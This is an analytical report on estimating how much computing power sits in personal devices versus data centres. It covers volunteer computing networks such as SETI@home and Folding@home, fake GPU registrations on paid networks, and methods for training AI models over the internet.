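Sales figures also don't show who bought a card. According to Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices*, Peddie's data cannot separate gamers from other sources of demand, so a start-up that fills a server room with RTX 5090s adds to the same total. The number of cards sold per new desktop PC gives a hint, since a high number suggests that many people are upgrading old machines. But it fell from 89 per 100 in the second quarter of 2026 to 65 in the third, mostly because shipments of desktop processors rose by 24%.

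Second-hand sales cause both overcounts and undercounts. A used graphics card sold within a country is still part of the national stock, so a researcher who removes it from the count when its first owner upgrades will count too few. A used phone sold abroad should move from one country's stock to another's, but figures for new sales don't record this.

Surveys can show what happens to old machines. Spain's statistics office, INE, found that among people who had replaced or stopped using a desktop computer, 39% (about 5.6 million people) kept it at home, 31% took it to a shop or collection point, and 13% sold it or gave it away. The computers kept at home may still work, but an estimate that assumes a fixed lifetime would leave them out, while a survey that only asked whether a household has a computer might count them as in use. Few people could tell an interviewer which graphics chip they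 own, so surveys are better at counting machines than at measuring their speed. In business surveys, the person who answers may also not know what every department has bought.

Trade data are useful for countries that import nearly all their hardware. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) use them to track imports of AI-related goods. Customs records give values in money, so a rise in prices can look like a rise in computing power unless the researcher corrects for it. Two countries' records of the same trade may also differ. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Even correctly recorded imports may not stay where they arrive. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that the Singaporean cloud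 company Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Gaming cards are probably even harder to track, because they fit in a suitcase, whereas these chips are in racks of servers that governments are actively looking for.

Software telemetry, the data programs collect about the machines they run on, gives the most detail about chip models. The best-known example is the monthly hardware survey by Valve, which runs the PC game shop Steam. It gives the share of participants who have each graphics card. To estimate a national stock, a researcher must multiply these shares by the number of gaming PCs in the country, which must come from another source. The survey also misses computers without Steam, including most office machines, and can overcount shared ones. In 2018 Valve corrected several months of results that had overcounted customers of internet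 cafés.

Smaller telemetry projects can be less representative. BSD-Hardware.info (2024) collects data from volunteers who use BSD, a family of free operating systems. Its report for April 2024 covers about 530 computers, of which at least 68% ran OPNsense, a system for network firewalls. That share reflects who chose to take part, so it cannot be generalised to computers worldwide.

Researchers can check a total by working backwards from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two colleagues' separate estimates of China's AI compute. One added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and access to Western clouds, and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI services need and reached 2.8 million. The second estimate assumes that 20% of the chips are working at any moment. With 10% the result would be 5.6 million,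 and with 30% it would be 1.9 million. The author considers both plausible, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems. The method would be even harder to apply to phones and home computers, since most of their work never passes through a company that could report it.

### The last full inventory of the world's computers

The most thorough attempt at a full count is now almost 20 years out of date. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) covers 60 digital and analogue technologies from 1986 to 2007. It calculates nominal computing capacity from the number of devices and their speed in instructions per second, using about 300 sources for computing alone.

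They estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity*, give the breakdown by device after a small revision:

| Type of computer | Share of general-purpose capacity in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Personal computers, including laptops | 66% |
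| Games consoles | 25% |
| Mobile phones and handheld organisers | 6% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% |

In 2007, about 97% of this capacity was in devices people kept at home, on their desks or in their pockets. A count limited to servers and supercomputers, like the one China uses today, would have excluded nearly all of it.

The inventory is harder to apply to AI, because Hilbert and López grouped graphics processors with chips that do one fixed job, such as microwave oven controllers, rather than with general-purpose computers. Including these chips raises the total for 2007 to 196 × 10^18 instructions per second, of which general-purpose computers made up 3% and graphics processors the largest part. Developers now use graphics processors for most AI work, so the same classification today would leave an H100 out of the general-purpose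 total. Instructions per second also cannot be converted directly into FLOP/s, since one instruction may perform many arithmetic operations or none.

Hilbert and López also estimated that people used 6–9% of the general-purpose capacity over the two decades, by multiplying the capacity of each kind of machine by the hours users reported spending on it. The real share was lower, because a computer rarely runs at full speed while someone types on it.

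Later updates, some with figures for 168 or more countries, cover storage and telecommunications but not computing, so there is no inventory of this kind for individual countries.

The economist Brad DeLong's rough guess for 2026, in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, puts data-centre compute too low by a factor of about 100. It builds on Hilbert and López and puts the world's total at 10^22 8-bit operations per second, with about 4% of that in data centres and other heavily used systems. The total is equivalent to only about 5 million H100s, and 4% of it to 200,000, whereas Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The guess therefore doesn't support DeLong's conclusion that most of the world's compute is in pockets and on desks, though that conclusion would have been right in 2007.

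### Devices and data-centre chips in 2026

Recent totals for data-centre chips differ mainly because they refer to different dates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, published in December 2025, gives 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales at about 12 million by mid-2025, 16 million by September and 20 million by December. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes Epoch AI's latest comparison, in which the total grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That brings it to about 31 million.

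These figures cover chips sold, some of which are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation takes. The totals are also based on the type of chip, wherever it is located, so they include H100s in a hospital's server room. Some of the hardware that firms own outside data centres is therefore already in the 31 million, but nobody knows how much.

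There is no comparable total for devices, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. Manufacturers shipped 44.8 million desktop graphics cards in 2025, according to eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly*, and another 24.3 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Including the third quarter of 2026, the total is about 80 million cards in 21 months.

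According to the same article, the 12.5 million cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 were the most in any quarter since early 2022. Manufacturers must therefore have shipped fewer than 138 million cards in the eleven quarters from April 2022 to December 2024.

The table assumes that every card runs at 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit format, about half the speed of an RTX 5090. This is a high estimate, since most buyers choose cheaper cards and older cards are slower. The table also assumes that four billion smartphones are in use, at 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s each.

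| Hardware | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards shipped January 2025 to September 2026 | 80 million | 8 million |
| Desktop cards shipped April 2022 to December 2024 | under 138 million | under 14 million |
| Smartphones | 4 billion | 8 million |
| Data-centre AI chips sold by mid-2026 | – | about 31 million |

Cards and phones therefore come to between 16 and 30 million H100-equivalents. Other devices add less:

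- **Gaming laptops.** NVIDIA shipped about 6.1 million graphics processors for notebooks and compact PCs in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate for 21 months and half the speed of the desktop cards, they would add about 2 million H100-equivalents.
- **AI-capable PCs.** Tom's Hardware reports shipments of 75.5 million PC graphics processors of all kinds in the same quarter, of which it estimates that about 20 million were separate chips. The other 55 million or so were built into ordinary processors. Many of these also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit for running AI models, but shipment totals don't separate them. Every 100 million laptops with an NPU that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second would add about 2 million H100-equivalents in 8-bit format.
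- **Cars.** Tesla has sold more than eight million cars, most with a computer for automated driving. Tesla rated the 2019 version at 144 trillion operations per second, so eight million of them would add about 0.6 million H100-equivalents in 8-bit format. Most other cars have much weaker chips.

Counts of phones with AI features are an imperfect measure of computing hardware, because a feature can run partly in the cloud. Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centers* (2025), a consultancy report that argues for running AI on devices, quotes a Samsung executive who expected AI features on more than 400 million Galaxy devices by the end of 2025. That figure reflects Samsung's software plans as much as its hardware.

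Devices' share of computing power is shrinking quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, new desktop cards added about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the generous speed assumed above. Epoch AI reports on its *Data Insights* page that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips that quarter. It also finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Peddie forecasts that desktop card sales will fall to 33.6 million in 2028. New cards will be faster, but probably not by enough to keep pace with data centres.

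Outside the United States and China, devices may have more nominal computing capacity than data-centre chips. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, all other countries combined have about 5.6 million H100-equivalents. Phones and gaming cards are spread much more evenly across countries. If those other countries have 60% of the world's devices, their devices have 1.6 to 3.8 times the nominal capacity of their data-centre chips.

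### How advertised speeds inflate the comparison

Comparing devices with data-centre chips requires measuring both in the same number format, which is difficult to do from advertised speeds. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* compares an H100 with an iPhone 16, whose NPU does 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

| Format | How many times faster the H100 is |
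|---|---|
| 32-bit | 20–30 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 137 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity on the H100 | 275 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 56 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity on the H100 | 113 |

The phone compares best with an H100 in 32-bit format, because most of the H100's speed comes from its circuits for shorter numbers. The phone compares better in 8-bit than in 16-bit because it has its own specialised circuit, the NPU.

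The largest errors come from comparing figures in different rows. Dividing the H100's 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second by the phone's advertised 35 trillion gives 28 iPhones per H100. The correct number is 137 when both are measured in 16-bit format, so the mixed comparison makes the phone look almost five times as fast as it is.

Advertised speeds can also make laptops look faster relative to an H100 than they are. The advertised figure is normally for 8-bit operations, so a laptop advertised at 40 trillion operations per second has one-fiftieth of the H100's speed in that format. Comparing the same figure with the H100's 16-bit speed doubles the share to one twenty-fifth. If the manufacturer also assumed sparsity, the laptop's actual share is only about one-hundredth. The error can be even larger for gaming cards. An RTX 5090 would count as more than three H100s by its advertised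 speed, instead of about a fifth of one.

### An invented country

The effect on a national total is easiest to see in an example. Suppose an invented country has one million gaming cards at 10^14 FLOP/s, 40 million phones at 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and data centres with 50,000 H100-equivalents, all in 16-bit format:

gaming cards: 1,000,000 × 10^14 = 10^20 FLOP/s = 100,000 H100-equivalents

phones: 40,000,000 × 2 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s = 80,000 H100-equivalents

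The devices total 180,000 H100-equivalents, 3.6 times the capacity of the data centres. This is nominal capacity, before subtracting the losses that would occur if someone used the devices together.

Suppose the statistics office estimated these numbers from sales. People buy 200,000 cards a year, which the office assumes will last five years, and 10 million phones a year, which it assumes will last four. If both last only three years, there are 600,000 cards and 30 million phones, and the ratio falls to 2.4. If cards last eight years and phones six, the ratio rises to 5.6. That overstates the increase because the additional devices are old, and if they run at half the speed of the others, the ratio is 4.6.

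Changing the number format has a larger effect. The 8-bit case below assumes that each card runs at four times its 16-bit speed, as in NVIDIA's figures for the RTX 5090 with running totals stored in 16 bits, and that each phone's NPU does 10 trillion operations per second. In the 32-bit case, cards and phones run at half their 16-bit speeds. The last row shows the effect of mistakenly using advertised speeds for the devices (4-bit with sparsity for cards, 8-bit for phones) while keeping the data centres in 16-bit.

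| Assumption | Devices (H100-equivalents) | Ratio to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, 16-bit | 180,000 | 3.6 |
| All devices last three years | 120,000 | 2.4 |
| Cards last eight years and phones six | 280,000 | 5.6 |
| The same, with the additional devices at half speed | 230,000 | 4.6 |
| 8-bit | 404,000 | 8.1 |
| 32-bit | 1,340,000 | 27 |
| Advertised device speeds against 16-bit data centres | 2,000,000 | 40 |

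The ratio varies by a factor of about two across plausible hardware lifetimes, and by a factor of more than seven across number formats. The 32-bit result is the least relevant to AI, because almost nobody trains or runs large models mainly in that format. But China used 32-bit for its national totals until recently, and adding personal devices to totals of that kind would have made a country's data centres look almost negligible.

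## How much of that hardware can a pooled network use?

In many countries, personal devices may have more nominal capacity than data centres, but volunteer networks have attracted at most about one in a thousand of the world's computers. These networks also get only part of the work those computers could do. Payment may attract more owners, but it also gives people a reason to register machines that do not exist.

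What a pool can deliver is its nominal capacity after a chain of losses:

effective compute = nominal capacity × share of owners who join × share of time available × share of devices with enough memory × share of peak speed reached × share of work left after checks

The losses multiply, so five fractions of 50% leave only 3% of the original capacity.

Organisers can measure most of these fractions from their own records. Software on each machine logs the machine's memory and the hours when it is on and free to compute. Organisers measure speed by timing a job with a known number of operations, then compare the result with the manufacturer's peak. The loss from checks is the share of completed work that only repeats other work or turns out to be wrong. The share of owners who join is harder to measure because it requires an estimate of how many such devices exist, which depends on uncertain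 sales and lifetimes.

### What SETI@home got from 332,000 computers

Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, worked through a chain like this for SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. The volunteers ran BOINC, free software from the University of California, Berkeley, that hands out jobs and collects results for many scientific projects. Their February 2006 data cover about 332,000 computers that had completed work in the previous two weeks.

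| Step | Fraction | Speed left (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed of all the computers | – | 535 |
| BOINC is running | 0.81 | 433 |
| The owner's settings allow it to compute | 0.84 | 364 |
| Other programs leave the processor free | 0.90 | 327 |
| The owner gives the time to SETI@home and not to another project | 0.92 | 300 |
| Each job runs on two computers | 0.50 | 150 |

SETI@home could therefore use 28% of the speed of the computers that had joined. That figure may be too high, because Anderson and Fedak's conclusion gives a sustained rate of 95.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 18%, and does not explain the difference.

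The table leaves out three of the losses in the longer chain. BOINC measured each computer's speed with a test calculation, so the 535 trillion is already below the manufacturers' peak. Almost every computer had enough memory for SETI@home, which needed 32 megabytes when the average computer had 819. But most gaming cards have too little graphics memory for an AI model that needs 24 gigabytes.

The third omission is by far the largest. Anderson and Fedak estimated that about a million of the world's billion PCs, or 0.1%, took part in any volunteer project. They thought this share could grow 10- or 100-fold as projects became more varied and better publicised.

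Keeping volunteers was also a problem. Computers that left SETI@home had stayed for an average of 91 days, so the project needed roughly 3,600 new ones a day to maintain its numbers. The true average was somewhat longer, because the calculation left out computers that were still active. But some climate simulations took months of processor time on a typical machine, and many computers would have left before finishing one.

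### Why multiplying averages can mislead

Anderson and Fedak assumed that the fractions were independent, for example that fast computers were on for the same share of the day as slow ones. If this is wrong, multiplying the averages gives the wrong total.

Suppose a pool has two computers. One has a speed of 10 and is available 80% of the time, and the other has a speed of 1 and is available 20% of the time. Together they deliver 8 + 0.2 = 8.2. Multiplying their combined speed of 11 by their average availability of 50% gives only 5.5. If their availabilities are swapped, they deliver 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, but the same calculation still gives 5.5, almost twice the correct answer.

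Both patterns are plausible for gaming cards. Enthusiasts who own fast cards may be more eager to join and leave their machines on all night, but they may also play games for more hours. Cards with more memory also tend to be faster. If 10% of cards have enough memory for a model and are three times as fast as the others, they account for 25% of the total speed.

The protein-simulation network Folding@home offers some evidence that new members can differ from old ones. In *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on the project's forum, a user copied its official statistics during the rush to join in March 2020. The number of processors had grown 3.5-fold and total speed almost 10-fold, so the average newcomer brought about 3.5 times the speed of an existing member. However, the statistics page had just changed its format, which may account for part of the difference.

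A pool's organisers can avoid the problem by multiplying the fractions for each machine separately and then adding the results. A statistics office usually has only averages, so its estimate could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

### From a potential of hundreds of EFLOPS to 15 PFLOPS

Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, estimated that volunteers could supply much more. The world had more than two billion consumer computers, and a new one had a peak speed of about 3 trillion FLOP/s including its graphics processor, for a total of 6,000 EFLOP/s. Studies suggested that 5–10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that desktop computers are available about 60% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives 180 to 360 EFLOP/s. Phones and tablets, available about 40% of the time, would add more.

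The actual average at the time was 93 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP/s), about 1/2,000 of the low end of that range. Most of the gap comes from low participation. About 700,000 devices took part, 0.035% of two billion, because most owners had presumably never heard of volunteer computing. The rest comes from speed, since each device delivered about 133 billion FLOP/s on average, around 4% of the peak that Anderson assumed for a new computer.

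Participation has since fallen sharply. The 2010 figures below are from Guinness World Records' *largest computing grid*.

| Date | Active computers | Average speed (PFLOPS) | Speed per computer (billion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | 528,000 | 5.4 | 10 |
| End of 2018 | 700,000 | 93 | 133 |
| August 2026 | 131,000 | 15.2 | 116 |

The 2018 figures cover volunteer computing in general, so they may include a few projects that do not use BOINC, but that could hardly explain an 84% drop in speed. Speed per computer also fell slightly even though new hardware was much faster, probably in part because most of the better-known remaining projects have no software for graphics cards. The average speed of the whole BOINC network is now about equal to the peak 32-bit speed of 230 H100s.

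Volunteers' computers used to be far cheaper for scientists than rented ones. Anderson put the cost of running a typical project at about $100,000 a year for 1 PFLOPS, against $42 million to rent the same speed from Amazon. The Amazon figure came from a much older comparison of cloud services. Today, 15 H100s have a peak 32-bit speed of 1 PFLOPS, and renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $390,000 a year. Renting enough chips to sustain 1 PFLOPS at 40% of peak would cost about $1 million a year. Volunteers' computers would still be cheaper, but by a factor of about 10 instead of 420.

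These speeds are estimates based on "credit", the points that volunteers earn for completed jobs. Anderson defines one credit as a day's work by a processor running at a billion FLOP/s, so a million credits a day would equal 1 PFLOPS. But the code for BOINC's statistics page divides daily credit by 200 million to get PFLOPS. A researcher who applied Anderson's definition to the published credits would therefore get a total 200 times the official one.

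Credit can also overstate the arithmetic done. When jobs vary unpredictably, BOINC calculates credit from the running time and the processor's peak speed, then adjusts it to match the most efficient version of the program, which still runs below peak speed. According to Anderson, GPU programs usually reach a much smaller share of peak speed than CPU programs, and their share varies more from machine to machine.

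A slow internet connection can reduce the speed further. In Anderson and Fedak's example, a computer with a speed of a billion FLOP/s and a connection of 1 megabit per second can download 450 megabytes an hour. If an hour's computing needs more data than that, the processor has to wait. A gaming card at 10^14 FLOP/s is 100,000 times as fast, but a home connection of 100 megabits per second is only 100 times as fast, so the card can receive about a thousandth as much data per operation. This matters little for independent jobs with small files, but much more for training a model.

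### The cost of checking results

Volunteers' computers can return wrong answers by accident as well as through cheating. In 2010, researchers tested more than 20,000 machines on Folding@home and found memory errors in two-thirds of the graphics cards. Some machines also crash or never return their jobs, so the organisers must send the work to another machine.

BOINC's basic method is to run each job on two unrelated computers. It accepts the results if they agree and has a third computer repeat the job if they differ. The repeated runs use at least half of the pool's capacity.

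Adaptive replication reduces the loss. BOINC counts how many jobs in a row each computer has got right for each version of a program. Once the count passes a threshold, BOINC repeats only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. Most computers are reliable, so Anderson says the average number of runs per job falls from two to nearly one. If SETI@home had lost only 5% of its work to checks in 2006, its 150 trillion FLOP/s would have been about 285 trillion, with no new volunteers.

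Two correct results may still differ slightly because processors round numbers differently. Some projects accept small differences. For simulations where a tiny difference grows into a large one, BOINC can send both copies of a job to the same type of computer. AI models could raise similar problems, since two chips running the same model may produce slightly different numbers and occasionally a different word.

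### Folding@home's record

The best-known figure for a volunteer network is the 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s that Folding@home reached in April 2020, when people joined to help study the coronavirus. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in less than three months. By Anderson's count, a million devices were about 0.05% of the world's consumer computers.

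Zimmerman and colleagues had to estimate Folding@home's speed because volunteers' machines contact the project only at the start and end of a job, which can take from tens of minutes to a few days. They counted the processors that took part within a three-day period and multiplied the number of each type by an assumed speed. They assumed that every device was slower than a card released before 2015, and arrived at a peak of 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A machine counted in full even if it ran for only part of the three days. The project's website used a longer period, which would include more machines that were never on at the same time.

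Most of the difference between 1.01 and 2.43 probably comes from how the website counts operations. Folding@home's *FLOPS* page describes a "native" count, in which an exponential function on a graphics processor is one operation, and an "x86" count, in which it is 20, roughly the number an ordinary PC processor would need. A square root is one operation in the native count and 15 in the x86 count. Most operations are simple additions and multiplications, so the x86 total is only about twice the native one. The 2.43 figure is almost certainly an x86 count, equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^18 in native operations.

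Neither count is comparable with the 16-bit speeds of AI chips, because Folding@home's simulations mainly use 32-bit numbers, with some in 64-bit. Dividing 2.43 × 10^18 by an H100's 16-bit speed makes the pool look like 2,430 H100s, while dividing Zimmerman and colleagues' figure by the H100's 32-bit speed gives about 15,000. The pool's speed on an AI model could have been different from both estimates, since many older gaming cards have no tensor cores and gain little speed from using shorter numbers. Calculating that speed would require a list of the cards in the pool.

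Epoch AI uses the higher figure, 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, to estimate how large a pooled training run could be. A 100-day run at that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's training threshold. Zimmerman and colleagues' figure gives about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Both results assume that the machines could train a model as fast as they simulate proteins and that volunteers would stay for all 100 days.

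They did not stay long. By the end of October 2025, Folding@home was down to 24.8 x86 PFLOPS, about 1% of its peak and a quarter of the 99 PFLOPS that the forum user recorded from before the surge. Its capacity had halved every ten months on average, though it probably fell fastest at the start. A statistics office that treated the April 2020 figure as standing capacity would have overstated that capacity by a factor of almost 100 five years later.

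### Paid networks and graphics cards that did not exist

Networks that pay participants can attract far more hardware than those that rely on goodwill. Epoch AI estimates that the machines and facilities behind Bitcoin, which pays its participants in cryptocurrency, are worth about $30 billion. But most of that equipment was built specifically for Bitcoin and cannot run AI models. The estimate therefore shows how much hardware people will buy for profit, but is little help in predicting how many would lend a graphics card they already own.

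Networks that rent out graphics processors often pay owners in cryptocurrency too. Some reward owners for connecting a card even before any customer uses it, which makes false registrations profitable. Ahmad Shadid, then chief executive of one such network, io.net, said that in April 2024 about 1.8 million fake graphics processors tried to connect to it, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

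The people behind the fakes hoped to get a larger share of a new cryptocurrency io.net was about to distribute. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, some sold virtual graphics processors for this purpose, and others used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public list. Critics had already questioned whether the network had as many processors as it advertised.

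After io.net tightened its security, active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). CryptoRank puts the remaining number at 100,000, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. Some of the lost connections were from real processors, whose owners had to restart and update their software before they could reconnect. The number of real processors was between 10,000 and 600,000, a range too wide to be useful in a national total.

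An owner controls the software on their machine, so a network has to verify what that software reports about the card. It can do this by setting a calculation that only a card with the claimed speed and memory could finish before a deadline. CryptoRank reports that io.net introduced a test of this kind. The network has to test all its machines at the same moment, because otherwise one real card could run the calculation for ten fake ones in turn. It also has to repeat the tests, since an owner can remove a card after passing.

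Proof that a card exists does not show that it did a customer's job. To check the work, networks can run some jobs twice, as BOINC does, or mix in jobs with known answers. Anderson points out that these checks are weak when most answers are the same. If volunteers test whether large numbers are prime, for example, a cheat can always answer "no" and will nearly always be right. The remedy is to require extra output from intermediate steps that a volunteer can produce only by doing the calculation.

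A network may thus have more registered cards than cards that pass tests, and more of those than cards that customers rent. The number that pass tests is the best of the three for measuring available capacity, but those cards are not necessarily personal devices. In 2024, io.net planned to add H100s and A100s, another data-centre chip, from two or three suppliers of each in every region where it was expanding. Existing counts of data-centre chips probably already include these.

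### Which country does a pool belong to?

In 2006, about 40% of SETI@home's computers were in the United States and 10% were in Germany, but a university in California decided what all of them did. The pool was therefore about 40% American if counted by where the computers were, or 100% if counted by who directed their work.

Counting a network's capacity in its coordinator's country can shift capacity between countries without any machine having to move. In 2021, IBM transferred World Community Grid, a volunteer network for medical and environmental research, to the Krembil Research Institute in Toronto. Under that rule, the transfer shifted the capacity of tens of thousands of computers from the United States to Canada.

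Coordinators also have limited control. BOINC lets volunteers refuse jobs based on where the research project is located, and anyone can leave at any time. A government that counted a pool as national capacity because a domestic company ran it could lose much of that capacity in a political dispute.

Counting hardware by location is the most practical rule, because it matches how most statistics treat data centres and avoids counting the same card in two countries. But it depends on knowing where the machines are. SETI@home's figures used the countries that volunteers entered when they registered, and BOINC did not verify these entries. The entries roughly matched the computers' time zones, but a time zone cannot distinguish Germany from Italy. Paid networks may have to be more careful, since owners might lie about their location if customers pay more for hardware in some countries.

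Counting devices by location still does not show how much computing power a country's researchers can use. A small country with a research project that is popular abroad might draw on far more than all its residents' devices could supply.

### The invented country's gaming cards

The invented country has one million gaming cards with a nominal capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If 1% of the owners join a pool and their cards are available 30% of the time, or about seven hours a day, the pool has 300 H100-equivalents on average, before other losses. The remaining steps in the table are also assumptions, chosen for a task that suits independent machines.

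| Step | Assumption | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|
| All gaming cards | 1 million cards | 100,000 |
| Owners who join | 1% | 1,000 |
| Time available | 30% | 300 |
| Enough memory | 50% | 150 |
| Share of peak speed reached | 30% | 45 |
| Work left after checks | 90% | about 40 |

If the pool ran every job twice, it would deliver about 22 H100-equivalents. The country's data centres have 50,000, half the theoretical capacity of the gaming cards. At 40% of peak speed, the data centres would deliver 20,000, about 500 times as much as the pool would if it ran each job once.

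The joining rate is the most uncertain of these assumptions. At 0.05%, roughly the share of the world's computers that took part in Folding@home's surge, the estimate would fall from 300 H100-equivalents to 15. At 10%, the top of Anderson's range for people who have heard of volunteer computing, it would rise to 3,000. No other step in the table could plausibly change the result by a factor of 200.

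The average also hides how much the pool varies over the day. If most owners lend their cards overnight, the pool might have close to 1,000 H100-equivalents at three in the morning and almost none in the evening, when people are playing games. A worldwide pool can smooth this out across time zones, but a national one cannot unless the country spans many of them.

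## Can devices pooled over the internet train large AI models?

Separately owned machines can train large models together over the internet, but the largest runs have used data-centre chips, and the resulting models are well behind the best. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model announced in March 2026, performs about as well as a leading open model from 2023. Its training took roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. A run that relied mainly on gaming and workstation cards used one-fifteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

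### Why training is harder to share than volunteer science

SETI@home could send a computer a piece of radio signal and wait days for the answer, because no computer needed another's result. Training cannot be divided this way because a model learns in many small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. At the end of each step, the machines combine their proposed changes to the parameters, so each has to send and receive an update as large as the model.

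Epoch AI works out what this means for a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. It assumes 32 bits per parameter and two transfers per exchange, one to send the update and one to receive the combined result. If an exchange may take ten minutes, the largest possible model has:

60,000,000 bits/s × 600 s ÷ 2 ÷ 32 bits ≈ 560 million parameters

Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million, which is tiny by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and one exchange would take:

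2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60,000,000 bits/s ≈ 716,000 s ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per step, that is about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Adding more computers would not help, because each of them would still have to exchange the full update.

Unreliable machines are another problem because in ordinary training all the chips wait for each other, so one failure can stop the whole run. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, even though it owned and maintained all of them. Home computers drop out far more often, and nobody can send a technician to fix them.

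### Sending less data

The simplest remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the machines combine their changes. This cuts the traffic 500-fold and would reduce DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 years to ten.

The copies diverge between exchanges, which makes the combined model slightly worse. Epoch AI interprets experiments by Charles and others in 2025 as showing that going from one node (one copy of the model, which may run on many chips) to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes had the same effect, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one to reach the same quality. This extrapolates far beyond eight nodes, but it suggests that a very large pool could lose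 most of its computing power this way.

Machines can also compress each update. Rounding the numbers from 32 bits to 4 makes it eight times smaller, which would bring the ten years down to about 15 months. Another option is to send only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, divides most of the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position in the block:

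full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

The compressed block is 146 times smaller. Each machine records what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent.

### Splitting the model

Compression does not help a machine that cannot hold the model. In 16-bit format, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes, the combined memory of 42 RTX 5090s, and training needs several times more. Gaming cards can therefore help train a model of this size only if each one holds part of it.

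Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, splits its models into stages, each a group of consecutive layers. Several machines hold copies of each stage. A piece of text passes through one machine per stage and then back, so that each machine can work out how to change its layers. If a machine drops out, the software sends later work to another machine that holds the same stage.

This creates a new kind of traffic, because the machines have to send each other the model's intermediate results. For Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model, the results for one 4,096-token text came to 671 megabits at each boundary between stages. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three seconds, far longer than the computation. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that the intermediate results for each token, normally 5,120 numbers, can be rebuilt exactly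 from about 51, which cuts the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds.

This bottleneck matters less for larger models. If the model's layers become twice as wide, the machines send twice as much data but do about four times as much computation, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

### Letting remote machines generate the attempts

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, suits home devices better. A remote machine only has to download the current model from time to time, generate attempts and send them back. It never needs data from the other remote machines, and it can keep working with a copy of the model a few training steps out of date.

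Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes in this way to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Many of the nodes were probably not ordinary gaming computers, since a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit format, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

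Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a smaller project that clearly used consumer machines. Macs on home connections ran a small language model to generate attempts at problems, and a data-centre chip updated the model. Its success rate on problems it had not trained on rose from 29% to 63%.

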